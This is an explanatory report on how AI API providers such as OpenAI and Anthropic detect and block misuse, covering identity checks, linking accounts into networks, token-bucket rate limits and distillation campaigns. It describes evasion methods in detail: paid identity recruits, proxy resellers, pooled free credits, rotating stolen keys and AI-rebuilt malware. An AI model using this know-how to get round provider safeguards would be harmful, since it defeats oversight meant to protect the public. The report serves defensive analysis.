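# Blocking known misuse of AI model APIs, and whether the blocks hold when adversaries change

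## What a provider can see of its callers, and what a misuse signature is

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the company's servers and receive the model's answer. Most customers use this access to build ordinary products, but some use it for fraud or computer intrusion, or to train a rival model on the answers. To try to stop them, the companies check who holds an account, limit how much it can request, compare incoming requests with records of past abuse, and use other models to classify the purpose of a series of requests. All of these controls depend on the data that requests leave behind. An adaptive adversary, one who observes what gets blocked and changes in response, can alter some of that data easily and some only with great difficulty.

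### From the key to the response

To make a request, the customer's program connects to the provider's server from a network (IP) address. The two machines then set up encryption through a short exchange called a TLS handshake, whose details vary with the client software. A provider may have another company handle this step. OpenAI, for instance, uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt traffic sent to its US and EU regional addresses.

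The provider next sees the headers, short labelled fields that carry the API key and usually the name and version of the client software. It uses the key, a secret string, to look up the account and the organisation behind it, and through them an email address and a means of payment. The body of the request holds the prompt, including any standing instructions from the developer and descriptions of the tools the model may use. Once the model has answered, the provider also has the output, the number of tokens (the word fragments it bills by) and the time of each step.

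These fields show little on a single request, but a provider can learn a good deal by comparing them across many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes tracing groups of fraudulent accounts to particular AI laboratories through correlated IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Such comparisons need stored records. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. It classes account details, billing information and usage statistics separately, as system data.

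A business that serves a million people through one API key looks like one caller to the provider unless it includes an identifier for each end user in its requests. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them, and Anthropic also leaves the choice to the customer. The identifiers let a provider cut off one abusive user without cutting off the whole business. They help much less when the customer is the abuser, because the customer chooses the identifiers.

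### What the provider loses on indirect routes

Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell other companies' models on their cloud platforms. How the record of a request is split between the reseller and the model's developer depends on the platform. On Amazon Bedrock, according to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon keeps all prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days by default and may review them, but passes none of the content to Anthropic, which made the models. For an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, Amazon keeps nothing. For most OpenAI models, it stores only traffic that a classifier has flagged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The policy has already changed once. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS told customers that their data would leave AWS's boundary so that Anthropic could look for patterns of misuse.

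Google manages rate limits, invoicing and data handling for Claude on its platform, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Microsoft's Foundry divides the work in almost the opposite way from Bedrock. Anthropic processes the prompts while Microsoft manages identity and billing, according to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site that cites the company's documentation. An operator who spreads traffic over a developer's own API and two clouds therefore leaves partial records with three companies, and Anthropic reports that fraudulent networks do this.

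Gateways, which are lawful services that give developers one connection to many models, add another layer. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that the company includes a customer's end-user identifier in a hashed identity and never forwards the original. Requests without an identifier all reach the provider under one account-level identity, so a block that one person triggers can affect everyone on the account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a more transparent design, in which the gateway passes an opaque identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta in the field each company uses, even when a cloud platform serves the model.

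A proxy reseller, also known as a transfer station, sells unauthorised access to a model through accounts it controls, and has no such interest in helping. The provider sees the reseller's accounts, payments and addresses, and the prompts of many unrelated people are mixed together in those accounts.

The last gap comes from zero data retention contracts, in which a provider agrees not to keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. The provider can still run a classifier on each request as it passes, but it can't go back and compare requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually, while some serious risks become visible only across several. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that analysing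 each interaction and discarding it is not sufficient, because sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts.

The two companies first drew opposite conclusions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had imposed 30-day retention on business customers of its strongest models, while OpenAI was testing a technique to avoid retention. Both have since settled on a compromise in which the customer stores the data on infrastructure it controls and automated systems search that data for patterns. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while Anthropic's scheme sends alerts to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic was still rolling out its version in autumn 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero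 retention for a limited time, with real-time classifiers still running on all traffic.

### Kinds of misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) sorts eight months of cases into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Resale and stolen keys cut across these areas because people use them to get access for many purposes. A defender needs to know how differently each kind of misuse shows up in the provider's records.

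Much of the recent evidence about blocking comes from attempts to stop distillation, a standard training method. Researchers put a large set of questions to a capable "teacher" model, collect the answers, and train a smaller "student" model to imitate them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation becomes illicit when a company trains on another company's outputs without permission, usually after collecting them covertly and at scale. The most valuable material is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, because a student can learn the method from it as well as the result. Providers now mostly hide or summarise these traces. The collector needs a great many exchanges, and a defender can look for that volume.

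A stolen key presents the opposite problem. The account belongs to a real business that pays the bill, and only the use has changed. In one case from the Anthropic report, criminals took an AI key from a company they had broken into and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

Fraud can be invisible in a single request. The same report covers a group of fake dating apps that used Claude to play romantic partners, in about 2.36 million messages over two weeks. The instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed that users were paying to talk to people who did not exist. Cyber operations are also often hard to recognize from a request, since scanning a network or repairing a login script is routine work for people who defend systems. In dangerous biology, however, a single good answer may do harm, so a provider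 cannot wait for a pattern to build up. OpenAI currently blocks individual end users only for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

### Three grounds for a block

A provider may refuse a request because of who is calling. For example, Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. When an account appears to operate from there, the company can, whatever the prompts contain, demand proof of identity and ban the account if the user doesn't provide it.

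A provider may also refuse a request because it matches a misuse signature, which is a recorded feature of past abuse such as an address, a client string or a prompt pattern. One kind is the client fingerprint, computed from how the calling software connects and formats its requests, whatever the user asks. Signatures come from investigations, so abuse has to occur and the provider has to notice it before there is anything to match. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how staff detect suspicious activity, investigate it, attribute it where they can, ban the accounts, and then use the findings to improve classifiers and safeguards.

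The remaining ground for a block is what the caller appears to be doing. A behavioural classifier is a model that classifies a request or series of requests by its apparent purpose, without needing a stored pattern to match. In an example from Anthropic, a single prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill, look like someone assembling a training set.

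Each ground for blocking can catch legitimate users by mistake. A rule about callers catches honest people who share a trait with a banned operator, such as a country or a virtual private network. A signature catches them when the recorded feature is common, such as the use of a popular open-source client. Judgements about behaviour go wrong when legitimate work resembles abuse. For example, a company that runs thousands of similar coding tasks to compare models will look a lot like someone distilling a model.

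### What a change costs the adversary

Security analysts have a standard way of ranking indicators by how long they are likely to stay useful. David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks the traces of computer intrusions by how much trouble it causes an attacker when a defender blocks each one. File hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, are at the bottom because they change completely if a single bit changes. IP addresses come next, then domain names, then the artifacts that an attacker's software leaves on networks and machines, then the tools themselves. Tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning the attacker's way of working, are at the top. Bianco's example from the middle of the pyramid also applies to APIs. If a scanning tool sends an odd client string and the defender blocks that string, the attacker has to work out how the tool was detected and then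 fix it, which takes some effort even if the fix is trivial.

Bianco was writing about break-ins to corporate networks, so his pyramid fits model APIs only loosely and has no exact counterpart for accounts.

| Indicator at a model API | Nearest level in the pyramid | What a change costs the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text of a prompt | File hash | Almost nothing |
| Network address | IP address | Very little |
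| Account, with its email and payment card | Domain name | Some money and setup time; much more where the provider checks identity |
| Client string or client fingerprint | Network artifact | Diagnosis, then reconfiguring the software |
| Software that runs the accounts and collects outputs | Tool | Development time |
| The pattern of requests that the goal demands | Tactics, techniques and procedures | Working in a new way, or accepting less |

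The behavior in the bottom row persists because the adversary's purpose depends on it. A distiller can change accounts and wording and keep distilling, but one who stops collecting large numbers of answers has largely given up the aim. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) gives the general rule that the higher on the pyramid a defender can detect, the more effort and resources the adversary must spend.

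AI has complicated the ranking by making some of the middle levels easier to change. The Anthropic report describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware, then modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Those signatures were for files on victims' machines, not for API requests, but the lesson about effort applies to both. Bianco's upper-middle levels were hard to change because rewriting a tool used to take skilled labour.

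The other complication is that more durable signatures tend to be less accurate. Bianco called hashes the most accurate indicators, even though they are so easy to change that tracking them may not be worthwhile. Similarly, an exact prompt match almost never flags an innocent customer, but changing one word defeats it. A pattern of behaviour is far harder for an adversary to change, but many more honest customers share it.

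### Why most flags can be wrong

Accuracy matters so much because misuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is misuse. That makes 1,000 bad requests and 9,999,000 good ones. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the misuse and has a false-positive rate (the share of legitimate requests it wrongly flags) of 0.1%. It will flag 900 bad requests and about 10,000 good ones. The share of flags that are right is

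900 / (900 + 9,999) ≈ 8%.

Even with a detector that sounds excellent, eleven of every twelve flags fall on legitimate requests. Catching all misuse would raise the share of flags that fall on actual misuse only from about 8% to about 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold instead, from 0.1% to 0.01%, would raise it to about 47%.

Providers can also count flags by account. If ten accounts send the 1,000 bad requests, each collects about 90 flags in a day, while an honest account sending 100 requests will usually collect none. The ten accounts would stand out clearly if false alarms were random, but they are not entirely random, since a toxicology laboratory or a security firm will set off the same detector repeatedly. An operator could also use an account network, meaning many accounts run by or for one party. If the 1,000 requests came from 1,000 accounts, counting by account would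 add nothing.

Adaptation also undermines the original calculation, because the 90% catch rate describes misuse that the provider already knows about. If operators change their methods and the rate drops to 30%, the detector makes 300 correct flags a day and still makes about 10,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 3% are right. Honest customers are wrongly flagged as often as before, while the detector catches a third as much misuse. Some of the misuse has moved to another account, route, model or provider, which is known as displacement. A control's performance on the day a provider introduces it is therefore a poor guide to its value, which also depends on whether it still works after adversaries adapt.

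## Tying requests to accounts, and accounts to whoever runs them

A person or company whose account is banned can open another, and whether they do depends mainly on how difficult or expensive that is. Providers check identities to make it harder. They also look for accounts that belong to the same operator, so that they can close many of them after one investigation.

### The Sybil problem

John Douceur described the underlying difficulty in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper about peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files for one another. Someone who wants ten backup copies needs them on ten separate machines, but can tell the machines apart only by their messages, and one machine can send messages under ten names. Douceur argued that, without a trusted authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions.

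One substitute for an authority is a test that uses up resources, such as a computing puzzle that each identity must solve. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so a cheat with ρ times that participant's resources can solve ρ puzzles at once and pass as ρ participants (rounded down). That limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. If newcomers take it one after another, the cheat can reuse the same machine each time and create an unlimited number of false identities. Letting existing participants vouch for newcomers also fails, because enough false identities can vouch for more.

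A model provider controls its own accounts but has no independent knowledge of the people behind them, so it relies on email services, phone companies, banks, company registries and governments. Each check limits an operator only as far as the issuer limits how many credentials one person can hold. Sign-ups also happen one after another, so an operator can reuse the same card or helper unless the provider keeps records and compares them.

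### Five checks, from an email address to a passport

Email confirmation is the weakest check because it proves only that someone can read mail at an address. It takes an honest user a minute, and an operator can generate addresses automatically on disposable domains. Okta, an identity software company, found several such domains among the sign-ups at an AI video service with a free trial. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) counted more than 105,000 sign-up attempts at the service in one month from 251 IP addresses, an average of about 420 per address.

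Entering a code sent to a phone shows that the user controlled the number for a few minutes. Most honest users already have a number, although sharing it takes away some of their anonymity in the many countries that register SIM cards by name. Adversaries can get numbers too. Anthropic found that people working for Iranian state propaganda bodies had used virtual private networks (VPNs) and foreign phone numbers to register and verify Claude accounts. A number's country code is therefore weak evidence of where its user lives.

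Banks check the identity of their card customers, but the provider learns only that the charge went through. People without an internationally accepted card may not get past this step. Operators use stolen or virtual cards, and the card needn't belong to the person who signs up. In *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed a woman who opened a Claude account with an email address and a card that brokers had sent her in a group chat. If an operator uses the same card for two accounts, it creates a lasting link between them, which may be the card's main value to a defender.

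Business verification ties an account to a registered company. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may ask for a legal name, an address, a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant can act for the firm, and may compare these with official records. An established company has these documents, but a hobbyist or an informal team may have none. Someone running accounts for misuse has to register a company or borrow one, which takes longer than buying a phone number and leaves a public record, though that record doesn't necessarily show who controls the company. Anthropic reports that the Chinese AI company MiniMax ran a reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to it, so a provider that confirmed such a shell existed would not learn of MiniMax's involvement.

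The strongest of these checks requires a government identity document and often a live selfie to compare with the photograph. It proves that a person who resembles the photograph took part. OpenAI lets each individual verify only one account or organisation, so an operator needs a different willing person for every account. This directly addresses the Sybil problem, since governments already try to stop anyone from holding two identities. Honest users, however, must also hand over a passport scan and an image of their face.

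### The market for accounts

Finding people willing to verify accounts for others is cheap. Cheng, a journalist in Hong Kong, investigated resellers who recruit people in Indonesia, where Anthropic offers Claude, to open and verify accounts for buyers in China, where it doesn't. One recruit earned 16,000 rupiah, about a dollar. A student who brought in others kept 20,000 rupiah for each job they finished, and the person she had invited got 30,000. In November 2026 an Indonesian publication counted 28 offers of help with Claude's identity checks from 16 online sellers. Prices started at 65 yuan, about $10, and one storefront charged $20. Some of the brokers had already built the same business around cryptocurrency exchange accounts, with mostly the same workers.

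The prices, however, understate the effort of obtaining accounts. Software can attempt hundreds of email sign-ups from one address, whereas one team advertised a 1,500-kilometre motorcycle ride to collect Claude accounts. Buyers also take considerable risk. One seller warned that Anthropic might ban an account as soon as it had passed the check, and that the buyer would get no refund. An entrepreneur in China told Cheng that he had lost nearly 20 accounts, and that after another loss he might spend the money on Google's Gemini instead. Anthropic could count that as a success, but it would also move his use to another provider.

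Okta recommends that providers require a passkey, a cryptographic credential tied to a device, and has not yet seen one used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. Okta sells passkey technology, though, and fraudsters may have had little reason to deal with passkeys while few services require them. A passkey would probably stop cheap bots, but it would do less against paid recruits, who have their own phones.

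Other customers never handle an account, because they use a key to a proxy reseller's server. In a February 2026 letter quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that Chinese companies relied on networks of such resellers to get around its controls. Some customers use resellers for access, and others for the price. Okta found discounts of 70% to 90%, and investigated how one service, Poison Claude, which had 872 active users, could afford them. The service said it pooled Amazon Web Services accounts, each with $100 of free credit, and charged customers 5% to 15% of the official price per token. Another reseller claimed to use credits meant for start-ups, which run up to $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic.

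Resellers can earn more by keeping their customers' conversations and selling them as training data. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime used transcripts from such resellers. Some resellers don't supply the model they advertise. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sent its customers' prompts to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers.

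Poison Claude's prices give a rough idea of which operators an identity check could deter. At 5% to 15% of the official price, an account with $100 of credit brings in $5 to $15. If each account needed an identity check that cost the operator $20, the business would lose money even if no account were ever banned. The same check may not deter a laboratory that wants training data, because the answers may be worth more to it than the full official price. The $20 check would add $2 a day to the laboratory's bill if an account lasted ten days, or $20 an hour if it lasted an hour.

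Banning a single account is therefore best understood as a way to make access harder, and how much harder depends on how quickly the ban comes. Operators of large networks plan for bans, and according to Anthropic, they replace each banned account with another.

### The rules in late 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations as a way for developers to get access to its most advanced models, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. At first, one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. By August 2026, the limit was one account or organisation per individual, and OpenAI could ask for business verification, identity verification or both, depending on the product. It also planned to screen outside services that give users direct access to its models, starting on 20 November 2026, according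 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

Anthropic asks some users to verify their identity. Its *Identity verification on Claude* gives certain capabilities, routine integrity checks and other safety and compliance measures as reasons for a request. An outside company, Persona, collects the documents. A July 2026 change to Anthropic's privacy policy covers passport scans, selfies and facial geometry templates, which are measurements of a face. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said the change affected only a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that the change doesn't apply to API customers or to the Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic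 has a separate verification process for organisations.

Anthropic's rules on who may be a customer go further than its document checks. *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a revised policy from 12 November, accompanied by a regional policy that excludes people in unsupported countries and companies registered elsewhere if owners from those countries hold majority control, directly or indirectly. The regional policy covers the API, cloud platforms and resellers, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*, which adds that Anthropic describes the text as a clarification of earlier rules. An employee's passport doesn't show who owns the employer, so enforcing this rule also requires company records.

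Google requires new cloud customers to register a payment card before they can use their free credit, according to Okta. Resellers collect this credit in bulk, and the card requirement is a fairly weak check against that.

### Linking accounts into a network

An investigator usually starts with one suspicious account and searches for others that share a trait with it. A rarer trait is stronger evidence of a connection. Two accounts that pay with the same card are very probably connected, while two that use the same popular browser probably aren't. Several shared traits together can be strong evidence even if each is weak alone.

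In the campaign Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, the accounts sent identical traffic and shared payment methods, which suggested that one operator was spreading a workload across them. Anthropic then used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at the lab. For Moonshot, another Chinese lab, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans.

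Content can link accounts that share no infrastructure. Anthropic describes an influence operation by members of an Iranian opposition group who didn't share account infrastructure but worked from the same playbook. Operators also sometimes reveal who they work for, as the Iranian propaganda staff who had hidden their locations did when they named their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude.

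Anthropic says it tries to attribute proxy accounts to a specific organisation instead of banning them one at a time, because it can then take more comprehensive action. Closing a thousand accounts on one day disrupts an operator more than closing them over a year, which gives the operator time to replace them. The operator loses access at once and has to work out which shared card, server or habit exposed the network before building another. However, while investigators map a network, accounts they already suspect may continue to work.

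An account can also have more than one party behind it. Anthropic found that some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, since different laboratories often use the same proxy services. In such a case, shared payment cards and servers would identify the reseller, but only the requests themselves could show which laboratory had written them.

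### How false links arise

Suppose that 2,000 accounts use one VPN address and that ten of them belong to an operator. A ban on the whole address would hit 1,990 innocent accounts. Now suppose the investigator also requires an unusual software setting that all ten accounts share and that one ordinary account in 500 has. About four innocent accounts remain, so the share of flagged accounts that really belong to the operator is

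10 / (10 + 4) ≈ 71%.

A third trait of the same rarity would leave almost no innocent accounts in the group.

The calculation assumes that the traits are independent, but in a university they often aren't. Students share network addresses, sign up in the same week of term and paste the same assignment into the model. Each of these looks like separate evidence of coordination, but they all happen because the students attend the same university. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts because they are among the routes operators exploit most, so students are likely to face suspicion from the start.

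Errors can also accumulate when accounts are linked in a chain. If account A shares a card with account B, and B shares an address with C, a program may put all three in one network although A and C have nothing in common. If each connection has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five connections in a chain are right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

Anthropic found a shared commercial VPN address in two of three related cases of surveillance by Chinese security bodies. The address alone would be weak evidence, since strangers constantly share such addresses, but the accounts also had the same unusual purpose. A harder case involved Russian freelancers who were building software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which had done only ordinary freelance work. Even if every link was correct, whether those eight deserved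 a ban depends on whether accounts should be banned for what they have done or for who runs them. Anthropic's report gives no error rate for its links, so an outsider can't tell how many bans were based on mistaken links.

### When the account points to the wrong person

Anthropic discovered that one Claude account belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. The account's email address was a random string, and the operator logged in through proxies that an already banned account farm had also used. One customer spent about an hour producing a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox. A provider that saw only that work might reasonably take the account for a virologist's.

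When several customers share an account, its pattern of use doesn't reflect any one customer's behavior. A year of harmless requests from one customer could make another's dangerous request look like an exception, or one customer's request could bring suspicion on the others. A ban cuts off everyone, including people who may have thought they were buying a legitimate discount, and the provider still doesn't know who wrote the application.

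Requests made with a stolen key are tied to the key's owner instead of the thief. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks, compromising a French retail chain and probing an identity platform. Stricter verification at sign-up would not have helped, and a verified business might have attracted even less suspicion. In another case, a political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and rotated among them, which blended the attack into each owner's normal traffic.

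Thieves find many of these keys where customers have accidentally left them, such as in public code and mobile apps. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search for credentials. Other keys come from infected computers. Kirk examined data stolen from 5,871 machines and found dozens of valid API keys and thousands of unexpired session tokens. These tokens keep a user logged in, so a thief who has one can skip both the password and the second login step. One software architect learned of a theft from a $25,000 bill. At another organisation, unauthorised charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone contained them.

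The owner of an API key can prevent its misuse more easily than the provider can. Kirk recommends capping spending on each key and accepting it only from listed network addresses, so that a stolen key fails anywhere else. Okta suggests replacing permanent keys with access tokens that expire after a short time. A thief who copies one token can then use it only briefly, but malware that stays on the computer can steal new tokens as they are issued. Anthropic describes malware that waited for victims to reset their accounts and then sent the new credentials to the attacker.

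### Privacy, anonymity and exclusion

Providers have good reason to know more about their users. Anthropic argues that in advanced biology, the same question can come from someone developing a medicine or someone developing a toxin, and that a classifier given only the text can't reliably tell them apart. Information about the person and their institution can help, and providers use it to decide which users get special access. Not having that information can also hurt honest users. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no immediate way to identify its users, according to Techzine, and withdrew both models for everyone.

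Developers objected as soon as OpenAI introduced its checks. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one developer worried about what would happen to biometric data if a verification partner went bankrupt or was hacked. Another cancelled their API payments, tired of handing over identity documents that later leaked. SC Media notes that Claude users have made similar complaints about Persona retaining their data. Anthropic replies that Persona holds the images under contractual limits, that Anthropic views them only when needed, for instance in an appeal, and that it doesn't train models on them. These promises limit deliberate use of the images but offer less reassurance about a breach, since people can't change their faces as they would a leaked password.

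Anonymity also has legitimate uses. A dissident or an employee preparing to report misconduct may have good reason not to want their prompts linked to their passport. Anthropic says it will share identity data where the law compels it to, so a user's safety may depend on which government requests the data.

The checks also shut some people out. OpenAI accepts documents only from countries on its list, and its staff cannot override a failed result. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (October 2026) collected complaints from people who had lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One said he was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), some holders of Chinese passports reported losing their accounts,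 while others reported keeping them.

These reports don't establish that nationality caused the bans. Anthropic had not commented, and users who passed the identity check had little reason to post about it. If the company mainly asks for ID from people it has already flagged, some would have lost their accounts whatever passport they held. One user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic cited many signals and a review by staff.

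The complaints do show a mismatch, though, because Anthropic's policy depends on where people are and who owns their company, while a passport shows citizenship. A passport check can make an honest Russian abroad look suspicious and still pass a buyer in China who has paid for an Indonesian's document. A mistake also does more harm at Anthropic, where a user who fails the check can lose their account, than at OpenAI, where an applicant who fails keeps the access they already had.

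## Setting rate limits and quotas

Identity checks make an account more expensive for an operator, and limits on use reduce what the operator can get out of it. A rate limit caps the requests or tokens that a key, an account or a group of accounts can use per unit of time. Providers usually add a quota, which caps total use over a longer period such as a month, often as an amount of money. Because both controls only count usage, they work from an account's first day, before anyone has reason to suspect it, but they also restrict a busy honest customer as much as a distiller.

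### How a token bucket works

A provider could enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute by counting requests and resetting the count every minute. But a program could then send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next, for a total of 120 in two seconds. The token bucket, a standard algorithm from telecommunications, prevents this by restoring the allowance gradually. Its "tokens" are permissions to send a request, not the word fragments that models process, so "credits" is a less confusing name.

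A rate limiter might give each customer a bucket that holds at most 10 credits and gains one every second. Each request uses one credit, and a request that arrives when the bucket is empty gets an error. If a customer with a full bucket sends 12 requests at once, ten go through and two fail. Three seconds later, the customer can send three more. If the customer instead sends nothing for ten seconds, the bucket fills up and stops gaining credits.

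If a customer's bucket holds up to 10 credits and refills at one credit per second, and each request uses one credit, the customer can send at most 10 + t requests in any period of t seconds. That is 70 in a minute or 3,610 in an hour. The bucket's capacity limits the size of a sudden burst but hardly affects the long-run total, which depends on the refill rate. The provider can limit text instead of requests by deducting one credit for each text token.

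Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that its API uses the token bucket algorithm and may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second, which leaves little room for bursts. Tarjan's *Scaling your API with rate limiters* describes a looser version at the payments company Stripe, where each user has a bucket and can briefly exceed the cap during events such as flash sales. Stripe also limits how many requests a user can have in progress at once, because a few slow requests can tie up a server.

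### Requests, tokens or money

Requests to a model range from one line to a whole codebase, so providers set several limits and refuse any request that would exceed one of them. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's Start tier, the lowest of its standard tiers, allows 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. A customer who wants 5,000-token answers can therefore get only 20 a minute, or 28,800 a day. The output limit restrains distillers, who want long answers, far more than the request limit does, but the daily allowance is still generous.

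How much a limit restricts a customer also depends on what the provider counts. Anthropic usually doesn't count cached input, so a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% of them come from the cache. This helps coding agents, which resend much of the same material at every step. OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests towards the per-minute limit, so a program that keeps retrying without a pause may stay blocked.

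A spending limit counts expensive requests more heavily than cheap ones. Google can cap a customer's spending on its Gemini models over a rolling ten minutes, at $10 in the first paid tier and $200 in the two tiers above. At $10 every ten minutes, a first-tier customer would reach that tier's overall cap of $250 in a little over four hours. Anthropic caps monthly spending at $500 for the Start tier, $1,000 for Build and $200,000 for Scale.

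### Whose use to count

A customer who can create more keys could easily get around a limit on each key. Google therefore applies its limits to each project, OpenAI to each organisation and its projects, and Anthropic to each organisation. Anthropic's customers can also set lower limits for individual workspaces, so that a runaway script or a stolen key in one workspace doesn't use up the whole organisation's allowance.

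These limits don't distinguish between the people who use a customer's product. OpenAI advises customers to cap each user's daily, weekly or monthly usage, and to consider manually reviewing anyone who exceeds the cap.

An operator with 100 organisations has 100 separate allowances. If the provider has linked the accounts, it could make them share one. With a limit of 200 requests a day, the operator's total would fall from 20,000 to 200. A mistaken link would slow an innocent customer down instead of banning them, so a provider could reasonably act on weaker evidence than a ban would require. The three companies' rate-limit pages describe no shared limit of this kind, but Anthropic does impose usage caps on persistent abusers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

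### Limits that rise with trust

A provider can give every customer the same limit, or start low and raise the limit as the account builds a record. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all do the second. OpenAI moves organisations up as their total credit purchases grow. Google's second tier requires $100 in payments and three days since the first payment, and its third requires $1,000 and 30 days. Anthropic may start new organisations in an Evaluation tier, below its standard limits, to help prevent fraud.

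A waiting period has an advantage over a spending requirement because an operator with money can spend it quickly but can't shorten a 30-day wait. Anthropic has banned some fraudulent accounts less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. A new account banned that quickly never gets beyond its starting limit. Operators can open accounts early and let them age, but they then pay for accounts that may be banned before producing anything.

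Stolen keys largely defeat this approach, because a thief inherits the limit the victim earned over months or years. Limits on sudden traffic growth help a little. OpenAI tells customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a tenfold rise takes about an hour and a half. The rule mainly protects OpenAI's servers, and a thief who adds a modest amount to a large customer's traffic would not trigger it.

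### What the 2026 campaigns sent per account

Dividing a campaign's traffic by its number of accounts gives a rough idea of which limits could have stopped it. The figures for the four Chinese companies come from Anthropic, and the figures for the requests to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models come from The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

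| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 day | At most about 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | Under 6 |
| Extraction requests to OpenAI | 16,000 | More than 4,000 users | 2 days | Under 2 (under 4 in total) |

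Even Alibaba's average was only one request per account every 100 seconds. Alibaba was collecting answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, for which the Start tier now allows 1,000 requests a minute. An account could send a full day's requests in under a minute without reaching that limit, so an ordinary per-minute limit would probably have caught none of these campaigns.

A cap of 200 requests a day per account would have affected Alibaba and Zhipu but not the other three campaigns. Alibaba would have needed about 15,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to sustain its peak request rate. To slow Moonshot, a provider would have to lower the cap to about five requests a day, which is too few for almost any honest developer.

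A monthly quota can catch steady collection that a per-minute limit misses. At 860 exchanges a day, an account would use up the Start tier's $500 quota within 30 days if each exchange cost more than about two cents, and on the sixth day if each cost ten cents.

These averages probably understate how busy the accounts were. They include only the exchanges investigators attributed to each campaign, but proxy resellers also send other customers' requests through the same accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated traffic, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). A limit on an account's total traffic might catch more accounts than the table suggests. Zhipu's row covers only one part of its operation. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to the company over the same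 ten days, which would average about 1,100 a day per account if the same 273 accounts sent them all.

Averages can also hide a few very busy accounts, although some operators spread the work across their accounts, as Anthropic inferred in DeepSeek's case.

### What limits add to the cost of an exchange

A simple model shows how limits and bans work together. Suppose an account costs c dollars, the operator can make r exchanges a day with it, and it lasts T days on average before a ban. Each account then yields rT exchanges, so accounts add

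c / (rT)

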